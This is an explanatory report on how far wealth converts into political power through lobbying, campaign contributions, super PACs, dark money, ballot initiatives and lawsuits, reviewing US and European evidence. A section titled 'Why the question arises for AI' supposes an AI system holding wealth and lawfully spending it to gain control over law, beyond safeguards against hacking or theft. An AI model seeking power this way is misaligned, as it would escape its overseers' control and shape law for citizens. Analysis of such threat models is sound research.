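# Converting wealth into political power: evidence from lobbying and campaign finance

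## Political money and the routes it takes to law

For decades, political scientists, economists and lawyers have studied how far wealth turns into political power. They do this by studying political money, which is money spent by any lawful route to affect who makes the law or what the law says. The term excludes bribery because it is a crime. It also excludes the power that wealth gives its owner without being spent, such as when a large employer hints that it might move a factory abroad.

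Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where disclosure rules give researchers extensive records. Federal law there regulates political money mainly by limiting who may give and how much, and by requiring people to report what they gave or spent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The State of Campaign Finance Policy* (2025). How strict the limits and reporting requirements are depends on the route the money takes.

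### Lobbying

Lobbying is paid contact with officials to influence their decisions, including the preparation for that contact. Almost anyone may pay for lobbying, and there is no legal limit on the amount, but registration is required above certain thresholds. Under the *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) of the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House, a lobbying firm must register a client once its income from that client passes $3,500 in a quarter, and an organization with lobbyists on its own staff must register once it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. The client can be an individual, a company, a foundation, a union or a state government. Registrants must then file quarterly reports. According to the Washington Examiner's *The New Golden Age of lobbying*, these include the lobbyists' names, the issues, the agencies or chambers of Congress they approached,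 and the money involved.

Lobbying reports omit some lobbying and some of the companies that fund it. A person counts as a lobbyist only if they make more than one contact for a client and, over three months, spend at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying. Talking to a member of Congress or a White House aide counts as a contact, but talking to most career civil servants does not. A trade association need not name a company in its filing if the company pays dues but does not help plan the association's lobbying.

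### Giving to candidates and parties

A campaign contribution is money that a donor gives directly to a candidate or party, and federal law caps the amount. The Federal Election Commission's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025) lists a limit for individuals of $3,500 per candidate per election, with the primary and the general election counted separately. An individual may also give $5,000 a year to a political action committee, or PAC, which pools donations and gives them to candidates, and $44,300 a year to a national party committee. Companies and unions may not contribute from their own funds, though PACs affiliated with them may contribute. Campaigns must report the identity of anyone who gives more than $200.

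These caps apply to each recipient, and a donor may support any number of candidates. Someone who gave the maximum to one candidate in each of the 435 House districts, for both the primary and the general election, would spend about $3 million. Parties can take more from one person than candidates can because they keep special accounts for conventions, buildings and legal costs. Including those accounts, an individual may give national party committees up to $1,063,200 a year, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Federal Election Commission, which administers these rules, needs four votes for any major enforcement action but had only three commissioners in July 2025.

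Parties may now spend as much as they like in coordination with their own candidates. Until the Supreme Court struck down the limit in June 2026, a party could spend only $65,300 this way on a House race in most states. The Congressional Research Service's *Coordinated Party Expenditures* (2026) notes that the ruling does not by itself change how much parties may raise, because limits on giving to parties still stand.

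Rich candidates have the simpler option of paying for their own campaigns. The Federal Election Commission's *Candidate's personal funds* (2026) explains that candidates may contribute unlimited amounts of their own money if they report it, while a spouse or parent faces the same contribution limit as anyone else. This option is open only to people who can legally run for office.

### Independent spending and hidden donors

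An independent expenditure is money spent for or against a candidate without coordinating with any campaign. Since two court rulings in 2010, individuals, companies and unions have been able to spend any amount this way. Many spend through a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on independent expenditures but may not give to candidates. Super PACs must report their donors. They must also report independent expenditures of $10,000 or more within 48 hours and, shortly before an election, those of $1,000 or more within 24 hours. Foreign nationals may not make independent expenditures or give to candidates in federal, state or local elections (Federal Election Commission, *Foreign nationals*).

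Very large donors dominate this kind of spending. Cameron (2026), in *The billionaires who spent, won and lost the most at the midterms*, cites figures from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in US politics. One percent of donors supplied 98 percent of the donations to outside groups in the 2026 elections. The largest donor, Elon Musk, spent about $445 million, nearly 150 times what it would cost to give the legal maximum to a candidate in every House district. For someone with that much to spend, the caps on contributions mostly affect the route the money takes rather than the amount.

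Donors who want to stay anonymous can give through a nonprofit. If a donor gives to an advocacy organization and the organization gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's filing names the organization as the source. An organization that buys advertising itself has to name only the donors who designated their money for that purpose, so donors who give for general purposes normally go unnamed. This is why the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* cautions that the original source of a super PAC's funds may never become public, even though the super PAC reports its donors.

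Journalists call the result dark money. Legum (2026), in *$1.4 billion in dark money*, calculated that such nonprofits had given $1.4 billion to super PACs or spent it directly on the 2026 elections by about two weeks before election day, more than six times the 2018 amount. He says this total is too low because it omits some advertisements that criticized a politician without telling anyone how to vote. Those broadcast more than 60 days before the general election are left out, as are all those that ran online or by post. Petry (2026), in *Money in Politics Roundup*, describes unregulated online spending as a growing part of how donors avoid disclosure, so the missing share may well be rising.

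### Ballot initiatives and lawsuits

Two other routes can change the law without electing or persuading a legislator. One is the ballot initiative, a proposed law that goes to a direct popular vote after its supporters collect enough signatures. About half of the states allow initiatives, but the federal government does not. Companies and individuals may pay for the campaigns, and state law determines what they must disclose, so the quality of the records varies. The federal ban on foreign money generally does not apply to these votes. According to LexBlog, foreign individuals and companies may usually contribute to a ballot measure committee unless a candidate controls the effort or is very closely tied to it.

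Anyone injured by a law can challenge it in court if they can afford to keep going. A lawsuit ended the limit on coordinated party spending. In November 2022, two Republican party committees and two politicians, one of them J.D. Vance, sued the Federal Election Commission. They lost in the appeals court in 2024 because of a 2001 Supreme Court decision, then persuaded the Supreme Court to overrule that decision (Federal Election Commission, *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional*, 2026). Court records name the parties to a case, but it is often harder to find out who paid their lawyers.

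### How much money there is

OpenSecrets projects that the 2026 federal elections will have cost $11.9 billion once all the reports are in. International Business Times' *The Midterms Are Set To Cost Nearly $12 Billion* (2026) compares this with $8.9 billion in 2022, or about $10.2 billion after inflation. Much of the growth came from outside groups, whose spending rose by 85 percent to an expected $3.9 billion. The total covers candidates, parties and outside groups in federal races. Hamrick's *What Nearly $12 Billion Couldn't Buy* (2026) points out that it excludes state races and ballot measures. Advertising in governors' races alone was forecast to cost $2.4 billion.

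Bloomberg Government counted about $5.3 billion in disclosed federal lobbying in 2025, the latest full year, while OpenSecrets put the total at just over $5 billion (both reported in The Hilltop, 2026). Such counts can differ because a client and its lobbying firm may both report the same payment, and each analyst has to decide how to remove the duplicates. Total spending to influence officials is probably higher than either figure because the registration rules don't cover all of it.

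Both sums are small next to federal spending. Federal outlays reached $6.8 trillion in the first eleven months of fiscal year 2026, or roughly $20 billion a day, according to the Congressional Budget Office estimate in The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Hits $2 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). At that pace, the government spends the cost of the midterm election, including two years of campaigning, in about 14 hours, and a year's disclosed lobbying in a little over six. The comparison is crude. It overstates what is at stake because Congress does not reopen most of the budget in any given year, but it also leaves out valuable law, such as regulation, that hardly shows up in the budget. Still, the gap is wide enough that scholars have long asked why people do not spend far more on politics.

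### What the money might buy

The effect of political money depends on both the amount spent and the conversion rate, which is how much change in policy or office a given sum produces. Suppose a trade association spends $1 million on lobbying and Congress then passes a tax break worth $100 million to its members. The conversion rate was very high if Congress would have refused without the lobbying, but zero if it would have passed the tax break anyway. The rate can also fall as spending grows, so the average return per dollar may be high while the marginal return, the gain from one more dollar, is close to zero.

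The most modest thing political money produces is access, the chance to put a case to an official in person. Ballard Partners, a Washington lobbying firm run by a leading fundraiser for Donald Trump, took in more than $88.1 million in 2025, nearly four times its 2024 revenue. Sludge (2026) found that most of the firm's highest-paying clients were foreign companies, or had significant foreign interests, and wanted to use its access to the administration. The fees are good evidence that clients value a hearing, but not that they got the decisions they wanted.

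Influence means shifting some decisions. The suit over party spending is a fair example, because the party committees could sustain more than three years of litigation and got the ruling they wanted on one rule. But the decision belonged to the justices, and the same court had ruled the other way in 2001.

Control over law is the power to decide what the law says against opposition. A congressional majority has it when it passes a bill over the minority's objections and the president signs. A donor would have it if he could reliably assemble such a majority. Musk did not assemble one in 2026, when, by Hamrick's account, all seven Senate candidates he backed lost. Their losses show that even the country's largest donor can be far from controlling the law. But one bad year for one party cannot settle what money does in general, and nobody knows how those seven would have fared without him.

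Scholars and campaigners fall into roughly three camps on which of these things money usually buys. The first holds that money buys policy, so people and organizations with a lot to spend get laws that other citizens would not have chosen. The second holds that money buys little, because most of it goes to politicians who already agree with the donor or who were going to win anyway. The third holds that money can secure an obscure clause in a tax bill when few people are watching, but tends to fail on high-salience issues, meaning those the public follows closely.

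### Why the question arises for AI

An AI system that could hold wealth might gain power by spending it lawfully, and safeguards against hacking, theft or violence would not stop it. Lawful spending would be a safe way to gain control over law if enough money buys that control, but a poor way to gain power if money buys only meetings and the occasional technical clause. AI-held wealth here means assets that an AI system controls and directs, whether in its own name or through people and companies. It does not include the wealth of the firms that make AI, which is already being spent on American elections. Fortune (2026) reported that AI-related super PACs had spent more than $50 million on the 2026 races by late July. An AI system cannot vote or run for office, so the nearest precedents are other cases of politically excluded wealth, meaning wealth whose owner may not vote, stand for office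 or give to candidates. Companies are in that position, but they may lobby, fund super PACs and sue. Foreign investors without US residency have fewer options, but they can also hire lobbyists and can often pay for a ballot campaign.

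## The view that money buys policy

The argument that money buys policy depends on three premises: the rich want different policies from other people, policy follows the rich where they differ, and it does so because of their money. If the rich wanted the same laws as everyone else, their influence would hardly matter. If politicians followed the rich for some other reason, such as having grown up among them, spending more would not increase their influence. Most of the research, and most of the disagreement, concerns the second premise, that policy follows the rich.

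### What the rich want

How much the rich differ from other people in their policy preferences depends on who counts as rich. Ordinary opinion polls reach very few multimillionaires, so researchers usually study people at the 90th income percentile, whom this literature calls the affluent. The affluent mostly want the same policies as people with median incomes. *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns 2026) reports a correlation of 0.94 between the two groups' support for proposed policies, where 1 would mean that their support always rose and fell together. The affluent are not a solid conservative bloc either. *Polarization of the Rich* (Zacher 2023) describes their new allegiance to the Democratic Party.

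The very wealthy differ from the public more than the affluent do. In a survey of wealthy Chicagoans whose median wealth was $7.5 million, respondents were well to the right of the public on taxes, regulation and social welfare. Enns argues that the affluent therefore cannot serve as a proxy for the superrich. A family at the 90th percentile made about $155,000 in 2022, roughly what two public school teachers earn in Bakersfield, California. So the premise that the rich want different things from the public holds best for people who barely appear in the data on whose preferences become policy.

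### Whose preferences become policy

The most influential evidence is *Testing Theories of American Politics*, a 2014 study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They used 1,779 national survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether people favored a proposed change in federal policy. For each question, Gilens had estimated support at the median income and at the 90th percentile, checked whether the change happened within four years, and recorded which powerful interest groups took a side.

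Gilens and Page put these measures into a regression, which estimates how the chance of adoption changes with one group's position while the other groups' positions stay fixed. In simplified form:

adoption = a + b₁(average citizens) + b₂(affluent) + b₃(interest groups) + error

When tested separately, the preferences of average citizens (coefficient 0.64), the affluent (0.81) and interest groups (0.59) each predicted whether a policy was adopted. When all three were included in the same equation, the coefficient for average citizens fell to 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero, while those for the affluent and interest groups fell only slightly, to 0.76 and 0.56.

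A proposal had an 18 percent chance of adoption when one in five affluent people supported it, and a 45 percent chance when four in five did. Interest groups made a similar difference. The chance was 16 percent when five groups strongly opposed a change and 47 percent when groups strongly favored it. It stayed near 30 percent whatever average citizens thought.

The interest-group result comes closest to measuring the influence of political money, because the list included the ten industries that reported spending the most on lobbying. Business groups had a coefficient of 0.43, against 0.24 for mass-membership groups such as labor unions. Individual groups of either kind had about equal influence, and business did better mainly because roughly twice as many business groups were active on a typical issue. Being active costs money, but Gilens and Page counted groups rather than dollars, so their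 estimates don't show how much influence a given sum buys.

Gilens and Page think that, if anything, they understated the power of wealth. On 13 questions from a 2011 survey, the views of the top 2 percent of earners tracked those of the top 10 percent much more closely than those of the average respondent. If the views of the affluent only approximate those of the truly rich, measuring the rich directly should show a larger effect. Pollsters also seldom ask about tax breaks for one or two companies, where a lobby may face no opposition.

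Average citizens still often get the policies they want, because they often agree with the affluent, even when policymakers aren't responding to their views. Gilens and Page call this "democracy by coincidence", and it is why the same data can support very different headlines.

### Counting the disagreements

Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?* (2017), used the same 1,779 proposals to examine who wins when most affluent people are on one side and most middle-income people are on the other. Majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 proposals and agreed on the other 1,594, or about 90 percent.

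| Where the majorities stood | Proposals | Adopted | Not adopted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both in favor | 978 | 385 | 593 |
| Both against | 616 | 143 | 473 |
| Affluent in favor, middle against | 107 | 40 | 67 |
| Middle in favor, affluent against | 78 | 20 | 58 |

A group wins if a proposal it favors passes or one it opposes fails. The affluent won 98 times (40 + 58) and the middle won 87 times (67 + 20), a split of 53 to 47 percent, which is hardly domination. Bashir (2015) had already found the same near-even split in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*.

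This is compatible with coefficients of 0.76 and 0.03 because the regression uses all 1,779 proposals and accounts for how strongly each group felt, which a count of majorities ignores. Of the 978 proposals that both groups favored, 44 percent were adopted when the affluent were more supportive than the middle, compared with 35 percent when the middle was more supportive. Of the 616 that both opposed, 28 percent were adopted when the middle was more opposed, compared with 17 percent when the affluent were. Adoption leaned toward the preferences of the affluent in both cases, but neither group won at the other's expense because they were on the same side. When Branham and colleagues ran the regression on only the 185 proposals on which the groups disagreed, they could not tell whether either group's preferences mattered.

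The near-even split favors the affluent slightly more than it appears to. Only a third of all proposals passed, and when the two groups disagreed, the middle more often defended the status quo. If those 185 proposals had passed at the overall rate regardless of who supported them, the middle would have won about 97 and the affluent about 88. The actual result was nearly the reverse. Proposals favored only by the affluent passed 37 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for those favored only by the middle, though with so few cases the difference is borderline statistically significant.

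Of the policies that the affluent got over the objections of middle-income people, 15 were conservative and 8 were liberal, including wider access to the abortion pill RU-486, so not all of their victories were the kind that critics of money in politics have in mind. On economic questions, the affluent were better at blocking changes than at winning them. Of the 19 changes that only middle-income people wanted, 16 failed, but so did 12 of the 16 that only the affluent wanted. The poor did worse than either group. Proposals with majority support only among people at the 10th income percentile passed 19 percent of the time, slightly less often than proposals that no group favored.

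Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, defends his view by distinguishing influence from congruence. Congruence means that policy matches what a group wants, while influence means that the group's preferences helped bring the policy about. A group without influence can still get the policies it wants if it happens to agree with those who have influence, but it loses this advantage when they disagree. Gilens added that the affluent were twice as likely to see policies they strongly favored adopted. Enns (2015), in *Reconsidering the Middle*, replied that this result came from 5.1 percent of the data, and that equal treatment would have changed only about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004.

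The count is the better guide to how often ordinary Americans live under laws they oppose because the affluent wanted them, and the answer is not very often. Whether wealth gives power is a question about influence, and for that the regression would be the better guide, if it can be trusted to separate the influence of two groups that agree so much.

### Can the data tell the groups apart?

Bashir thought the method of Gilens and Page could miss the influence of average citizens. He simulated data in which they had real influence, with a coefficient of 0.41, and found that the method returned an estimate near zero in more than 20 percent of trials. Gilens replied that Bashir had built this result into his simulation. Bashir had kept only the roughly 5 percent of simulated datasets that resembled the real data in certain ways, and in those datasets average citizens looked weak. Without that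 filter, and without an earlier step that had shrunk the coefficients, fewer than 1 percent of trials produced an estimate near zero. Gilens also pointed out that overlap between two groups makes estimates less precise but does not by itself bias them.

Gilens has the stronger argument in that exchange, but some of Bashir's other criticisms still hold. The dataset counts at least nine questions about NAFTA, the North American trade agreement, as separate victories for the affluent, although there was only one agreement. The full model also explains just 7.4 percent of the variation in which policies were adopted.

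Enns raised a different objection in 2015, arguing that a gap in support between income groups need not produce a gap in policy, because the groups may still rank proposals the same way. For example, if 60 percent of the affluent and 72 percent of middle-income people want more school funding, while 40 percent and 52 percent respectively want a higher minimum wage, a politician who listened to either group would put school funding first.

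His 2026 article goes further, criticizing a method that Gilens had used earlier and many others copied. To get around the overlap in preferences, Gilens had kept only the proposals on which two income groups differed by more than 10 percentage points. Among the 723 proposals on which the affluent and the poor differed this much, adoption became more likely as support rose among the affluent, but not as it rose among the poor.

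Enns sorted those proposals into two groups, those the affluent liked more and those the poor liked more. Within each group, adoption rose with support among the poor. But at any given level of that support, the proposals the affluent liked more were adopted more often, and the sorting meant that these proposals had less support among the poor. When the groups are combined, these tendencies cancel out and the poor seem to have no influence. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each subgroup disappears when the subgroups are pooled.

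Enns simulated 1,000 datasets in which policy responded equally to both groups. Gilens's method produced coefficients of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost the same as in the real data (0.02 and 0.46). Correcting the method does not prove that the poor have influence, though. In simulations where policy followed only the affluent, the corrected method still showed the poor having influence, because the two groups' opinions are so similar. Enns concludes that the data are not enough to determine whose opinions policy follows.

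Simpson's paradox does not directly affect Gilens and Page's main regression, which used every proposal. That regression's weak point is its adjustment for survey error. Answers from different income groups can move together because the groups heard the same badly worded question, and Gilens and Page tried to remove this shared error. The adjustment cut the correlation between preferences at the median and 90th income percentiles from 0.94 to 0.78, which made their effects easier to separate. Enns argues that the adjustment is almost certainly too large and that the results change with its size. When he analyzed the public as a whole instead, public opinion and business groups both predicted adoption, and he could not tell which was the stronger predictor.

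Proposals that the affluent like more than others do are still more likely to become law, which is a problem for the critics. The statistician Andrew Gelman raised this with Enns in a blog post, *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires …"?* (2026), saying it sounded close to the original claim. Enns answered that it may be no advantage at all. In 1986, 17 percent of the affluent and 6 percent of the poor supported cutting Medicare by $700 million, so a better chance of passing the cut would have gone against the preferences of most affluent people, 83 percent of whom did not support it. His argument is reasonable for unpopular proposals but weaker for those the affluent strongly support.

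Party may explain part of the pattern. *The Party or the Purse?* (Lax, Phillips and Zelizer, 2019) examined 49 Senate votes from 2001 to 2015 and concluded that earlier work had overstated the influence of the affluent. When the affluent and a senator's own party's voters disagreed, the senator tended to side with the party's voters. The claim that average Americans have no influence now looks unsupported, and a modest tilt toward the affluent is more plausible. This whole body of data provides almost no evidence about billionaires.

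### Europe, where campaign money is scarcer

If campaign money caused the tilt toward the better-off, the tilt should be smaller in countries where politicians need less of that money. Germany is a good test because public funds pay for much of what its parties do. *Not Just Money* (Elsässer, Hense and Schäfer, 2021) compared German public opinion with later government decisions and found that policy there also followed the better-off more than the poor. *The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (Persson and Sundell) found a smaller inequality across a wider set of European countries.

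These results conflict less than they seem to. The German study, like the Gilens and Page regression, is about influence, while Persson and Sundell, like Branham and colleagues, measured congruence. In both Europe and the United States, estimates of unequal influence tend to be large and estimates of unequal congruence small. The political scientist Larry Bartels reached a bleaker conclusion about rich democracies in general. According to AcaWiki's summary of his *Political Inequality in Affluent Democracies*, he found that government outcomes tended to go against the preferences of people on low and middle incomes.

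The European evidence weakens the premise that money is the reason, because a tilt that appears without American campaign spending must have some other cause, at least in part. Richer people vote more, and legislators are mostly well-educated professionals who may share their outlook without being paid to. Governments may also fear that employers will leave, a form of power that comes from wealth but not from political spending. Still, the European evidence does not rule out money as a cause in the United States, since similar outcomes can have different causes, and companies lobby in Europe too. Enns also extends his criticism to European studies that relied on gaps between income groups, so some of the inequality they found may be an artifact of that method.

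### What donors get

The best evidence that money itself changes how officials behave comes from an experiment. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, worked with a political organization that was asking 191 congressional offices to meet its local members. All the members due to attend had donated to campaigns. The organization told some offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were donors, and told the others only that they were constituents. Offices that knew the visitors were donors made senior officials available three to four times as often.

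Random assignment makes this evidence persuasive. Donors normally differ from other constituents in many ways, and politicians attract money from people who already agree with them, so a friendly meeting with a donor proves little about the effect of money. In this experiment, the visitors were alike and only the information given about them varied, so knowing that they were donors must have caused the extra attention.

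The donors gained access, but Kalla and Broockman recorded only who was willing to meet them, not what Congress did about their cause. A legislator might meet a donor in the hope of another check and then vote as planned. The meeting might also be where influence begins. A reader who had won a local election commented on Gelman's post that candidates who ask people for money end up talking about what those people care about. Research on the returns to lobbying gets closer to actual decisions, but the firms it studies usually chose whether to spend, so it lacks the random assignment that made this experiment convincing.

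## The view that money buys little, and the puzzle of low spending

If money buys policy, people with a lot at stake should spend far more on politics than they do. The economist Gordon Tullock raised this puzzle in 1972, when American campaigns cost about $200 million. At a normal rate of return, that sum could have bought policy worth perhaps $300 million, but the government was making decisions worth hundreds of billions. Cato Unbound (2013) argues that buyers should bid up the price of such cheap favors until they are no longer a bargain, yet companies routinely pass them up.

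Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, argued that most donors aren't trying to buy anything. They give to campaigns much as they give to charities, because they care about the cause, find the election exciting or have a friend who asked. If donations did buy policy, some of the returns would be strangely high. One earlier estimate suggested that $192,000 from the sugar industry saved its subsidy in a 1985 vote. Five years of that subsidy were worth more than $5 billion, or about $26,000 for every dollar given. If such returns were widely available, we would expect investors to put much more money into politics.

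### Who gives, and how much

Candidates and parties raised nearly $3 billion for the 2000 elections, and Ansolabehere and colleagues estimated that $2.4 billion of it came from individuals. About 21 million people gave an average of $115 each, so few of them can have expected legislation in return.

Organized interests gave much less than the law allowed. A PAC could give a candidate $10,000 over two years, but the average contribution was $1,700 and only 4 percent were at or near the limit. If every active corporate, labor and trade PAC had given the maximum to every member of Congress seeking re-election, the total would have been about 40 times what they gave. Four in ten Fortune 500 companies had no PAC. A sample of 94 top executives at 12 large corporations gave an average of $7,500 in 1997–98, when the law allowed $25,000. That was about 0.05 percent of their pay, close to the 0.04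 percent of national income that the whole country spent on campaigns in 2000.

The long-run figures also fit the comparison with charity. Relative to the size of the economy, presidential campaigns in the 1880s and 1890s cost about three times as much as the typical campaign since, and that relative cost stayed roughly flat from 1912 to 2000. Government grew enormously over the same period, so if donors were investing in policy, they should have given a growing share of national income. National income and federal spending rose together too closely to separate their effects, so Ansolabehere and colleagues turned to elections for governor from 1976 to 2000. Campaign spending rose roughly in line with personal income, and state government spending made no detectable difference once they accounted for income. Larcinese and Parmigiani also link income to giving in *Income Inequality and Campaign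 Contributions*. They found that the 1986 tax reform, which favored wealthy taxpayers, caused a jump in contributions, mostly from the highest earners.

Campaigns have become more expensive since 2000. Bryner and Glavin (2024), of OpenSecrets, projected that the 2024 federal elections would cost $15.9 billion. The broadcaster WENY later put the total at $15.5 billion, compared with $15.2 billion in 2020 and $6.5 billion in 2016. Spending was about 0.03 percent of GDP in 2000, slightly more in 2016, 0.07 percent in 2020 and 0.05 percent in 2024. The $11.9 billion projected for 2026, a year without a presidential race, is under 0.04 percent. The share is no longer flat, but Tullock's puzzle remains, because the 2024 campaigns cost only about a quarter of one percent of one year's federal spending.

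The sources of the money have changed more than the total. In 2000, PACs made only about $20 million in independent expenditures. By 2024, Bryner and Glavin expected outside groups to spend more than $5 billion, about a third of the total, and very large donors dominate this spending. Ansolabehere and colleagues argued that millions of small donors protect politicians from special interests, because a candidate who can raise money from the public doesn't need a PAC's check. That protection is weaker when a single donor can outspend both candidates in a race.

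### Do contributions change votes?

Low spending would make sense if contributions had little effect on what legislators do. Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed nearly 40 articles that compared the PAC money legislators received with how they voted. In about three of every four tests, contributions had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support for the donor's position.

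A count like this has limits because a small study can miss a real effect. But the most obvious bias is that PACs give to legislators who already agree with them, which makes money look more powerful than it is.

Ansolabehere and colleagues compared corporate PAC contributions with scores from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that rates House members from 0 to 100 on how often they vote its way. In a simple comparison covering 1978 to 1994, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a change of at most 2 points, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican was associated with a change of more than 30. When they compared each legislator only with his or her own record in other years, the effect of contributions disappeared.

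This is good evidence that PAC checks seldom change recorded votes. It is weaker evidence that they seldom affect wording that a legislator quietly adds to a bill in committee, because that wording may never get its own vote.

### Average and marginal return

Political spending can be low even when the first dollars earn high returns, because returns can fall quickly as spending grows. Suppose a company wants Congress to correct a clause that costs it $1 million, and paying a lawyer $10,000 to draft the correction and explain it to a committee's staff is enough to get the change. Spending more on the issue after that would gain the company nothing.

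| Total spent | Total gain | Average return per dollar | Gain from the last $10,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $10,000 | $1,000,000 | $100 | $1,000,000 |
| $20,000 | $1,000,000 | $50 | $0 |
| $100,000 | $1,000,000 | $10 | $0 |

Suppose a company gains $1 million from its first $10,000 of political spending and nothing from spending more, so it sensibly stops at $10,000. A researcher who looked at its accounts would find a hundredfold return and might wonder why it didn't spend more. But that return is an average, and the decision to spend more depends on the marginal return, which is zero. Likewise, high estimates of the average return on lobbying don't show that firms would gain by spending more.

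This explains why a donor might stop early, but not why so many companies never spend anything. They should also want the high returns on the first dollars spent, unless opportunities for such returns are rare or hard to spot.

### What happens to share prices when a firm's candidate wins

Besides votes, politicians can offer favors such as a contract or a call to a regulator, which could be worth more. If investors expect favors of any kind to raise a firm's profits, its share price should rise. Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch used this idea in a 2020 study, which they summarized for the Cato Institute, to test what corporate contributions buy.

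The researchers looked at very close elections, where the result is almost random. Comparing firms that backed winners and losers across all elections would be misleading, because successful companies are better at picking winners. In a close election, firms that backed the winner should otherwise resemble firms that backed the loser, so a difference in their share prices afterward would measure the value of having funded the person in office.

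According to Kellogg Insight's *When Corporations Donate to Candidates, Are They Buying Influence?* (2017), an early version of the study covered 18,744 races from 1980 to 2010 and found that a win by a candidate the firm had donated to raised its share price by 0.05 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The data ruled out an average gain of more than 0.3 percent of the firm's value. The study also found no detectable effect in Senate races, in governors' races, or in elections before or after the 2010 ruling that allowed companies to spend independently. A second test, which used betting odds from 119 Senate races to track each candidate's changing chances, also found none.

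These results rule out large favors, but firms could still gain far more than they contribute. The median firm in the study was worth about $1 billion and gave $3,750 per election cycle. A gain of 0.05 percent would be worth $500,000, more than 100 times what the firm gave, much as with the company in the table. The study can't show whether firms receive such a gain. The close-election test also leaves out the politicians whose favors may matter most, such as a powerful committee chair with a safe seat. The betting-odds test reveals little about these politicians because their chances of winning barely change.

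Other researchers have found much larger effects. Akey (2013), in *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*, applied a similar method to close special elections, which fill vacant seats, and found that firms that backed winners gained 1.7 to 6.8 percent of their equity value relative to those that backed losers. Even the low end is more than five times the limit that Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch reported. *The Value of Corporate Political Connections* (2018) found that when members of Congress died suddenly, firms that had contributed to them lost an average of 0.60 percent of their value within a week.

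The effect of a single result on share prices is easier to isolate in a special election, because on a general election day hundreds of other results move prices at the same time. But close special elections are rare, so the estimate depends on few contests. Akey also thought the gains were too large to result from a few thousand dollars, and treated a contribution as a sign of a wider relationship. The firms spent an average of $19 on lobbying for every dollar they gave to a sitting member of Congress.

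One of Akey's examples shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of a contribution. John Thune lobbied for a railroad company before winning a Senate seat in 2004 with the help of the company's donation. In his first year, he added a provision to a transport bill that let the company apply for nearly $2.5 billion in federal funding. He might well have done this for a former client without the donation, and the application failed. Do, Lee and Nguyen found in *Political Connections and Firm Value* that firms whose directors had social ties to the winner of a close governor's race gained 3.89 percent in value, so a political connection can be valuable to a firm even if it didn't buy that connection.

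The larger study deserves more weight for the average corporate contribution in the United States, but its findings may not apply in every country. *The Economic Returns of Firms' Political Connections* (Braga de Melo and Pinho Neto, 2026) studied close mayoral races in Brazil and found that firms connected to the winner, including through donations, became substantially more likely to win public contracts.

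### Rival explanations

The simplest explanation of low spending is that contributions have little influence. If so, investors shouldn't care when the law makes it easier or harder for companies to give. *Campaign Finance Regulations* tested this with rulings that affected hundreds of millions of dollars in corporate giving, and found no apparent change in the share prices of the firms concerned. Some corporate giving may even waste shareholders' money. *Corporate Political Donations* (Aggarwal, Meschke and Wang, 2012) found that firms that gave more had slightly lower returns, which could mean that managers were indulging their own political tastes. But if influence is weak, it is odd that business PACs give so carefully, favoring party leaders and committee chairs. Ansolabehere and colleagues allow that such groups may get small benefits from their small contributions, perhaps at an ordinary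 return of 20 percent.

Another possibility is that politicians sell cheaply because they compete with each other. If any of 50 legislators could supply the last vote a donor needs, none of them can charge much for it. This would produce low spending and very high returns, but only if the donor had no rivals, because rivals would notice the bargain and bid up the price. Most firms don't bid, which counts against this explanation.

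Free riding could keep those firms away. Suppose a tax break would be worth $1 million to each of 100 firms, and getting it passed would cost $5 million. Together the firms would gain $95 million after that expense, but no firm would pay the $5 million alone, and each would rather let the others pay. Free riding also happens within companies, because corporate PACs raise their money from individual managers. Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch point out that even a chief executive would not personally gain enough to justify the contribution. So this explanation predicts too little spending on laws that help a whole industry, and more on benefits that go to one firm. It does not easily explain low spending by defense companies, which compete for individual contracts. In 2000, those companies and people associated with them gave $13.2 million, while the government spent about $134 billion on defense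 procurement.

Legal caps explain little about corporate giving. If the caps had limited how much PACs gave, PAC contributions would have clustered at the maximum, and they did not. The growth of outside spending suggests that caps may have mattered more for the very rich.

Chamon and Kaplan (2013), in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, argue that groups get much of their influence from money they only threaten to spend. Suppose a group offers the stronger candidate in a race $2,000 to support its policy and threatens to give her opponent $10,000 if she refuses. Refusing would leave her $12,000 worse off relative to her opponent, so she has as much reason to agree as if the group had offered her $12,000. The group offers the weaker candidate nothing, but he also has a reason to support the policy, because if he refuses, the group will give his opponent $10,000 instead of $2,000,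 which is $8,000 more for him to compete against.

In the simplest version of their model, the group's return is:

average return = 2θM / m

Here M is the most the group may give a candidate and m is what it actually gives. θ is the group's gain from a little more of its policy divided by the candidate's loss of votes from it, with both measured in campaign dollars. The group's total gain, 2θM, depends on M but not on m, so the less the group gives, the higher its return looks. If the threat alone is enough, the group gives nothing and the return is infinite.

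The model predicts that a group seeking a special favor will never fund both candidates in the same race and will mostly fund candidates who are sure to win. House elections from 1984 to 1990 fit both predictions. In 1990, candidates funded by the tobacco companies Philip Morris and RJR Nabisco won an average of 69 percent of the vote. But a company that only wanted access would also fund sure winners, so the pattern is weak evidence of threats. The model could also explain why share prices stayed flat after close elections. If both candidates gave in to the same threat, the company would gain about as much whichever one won.

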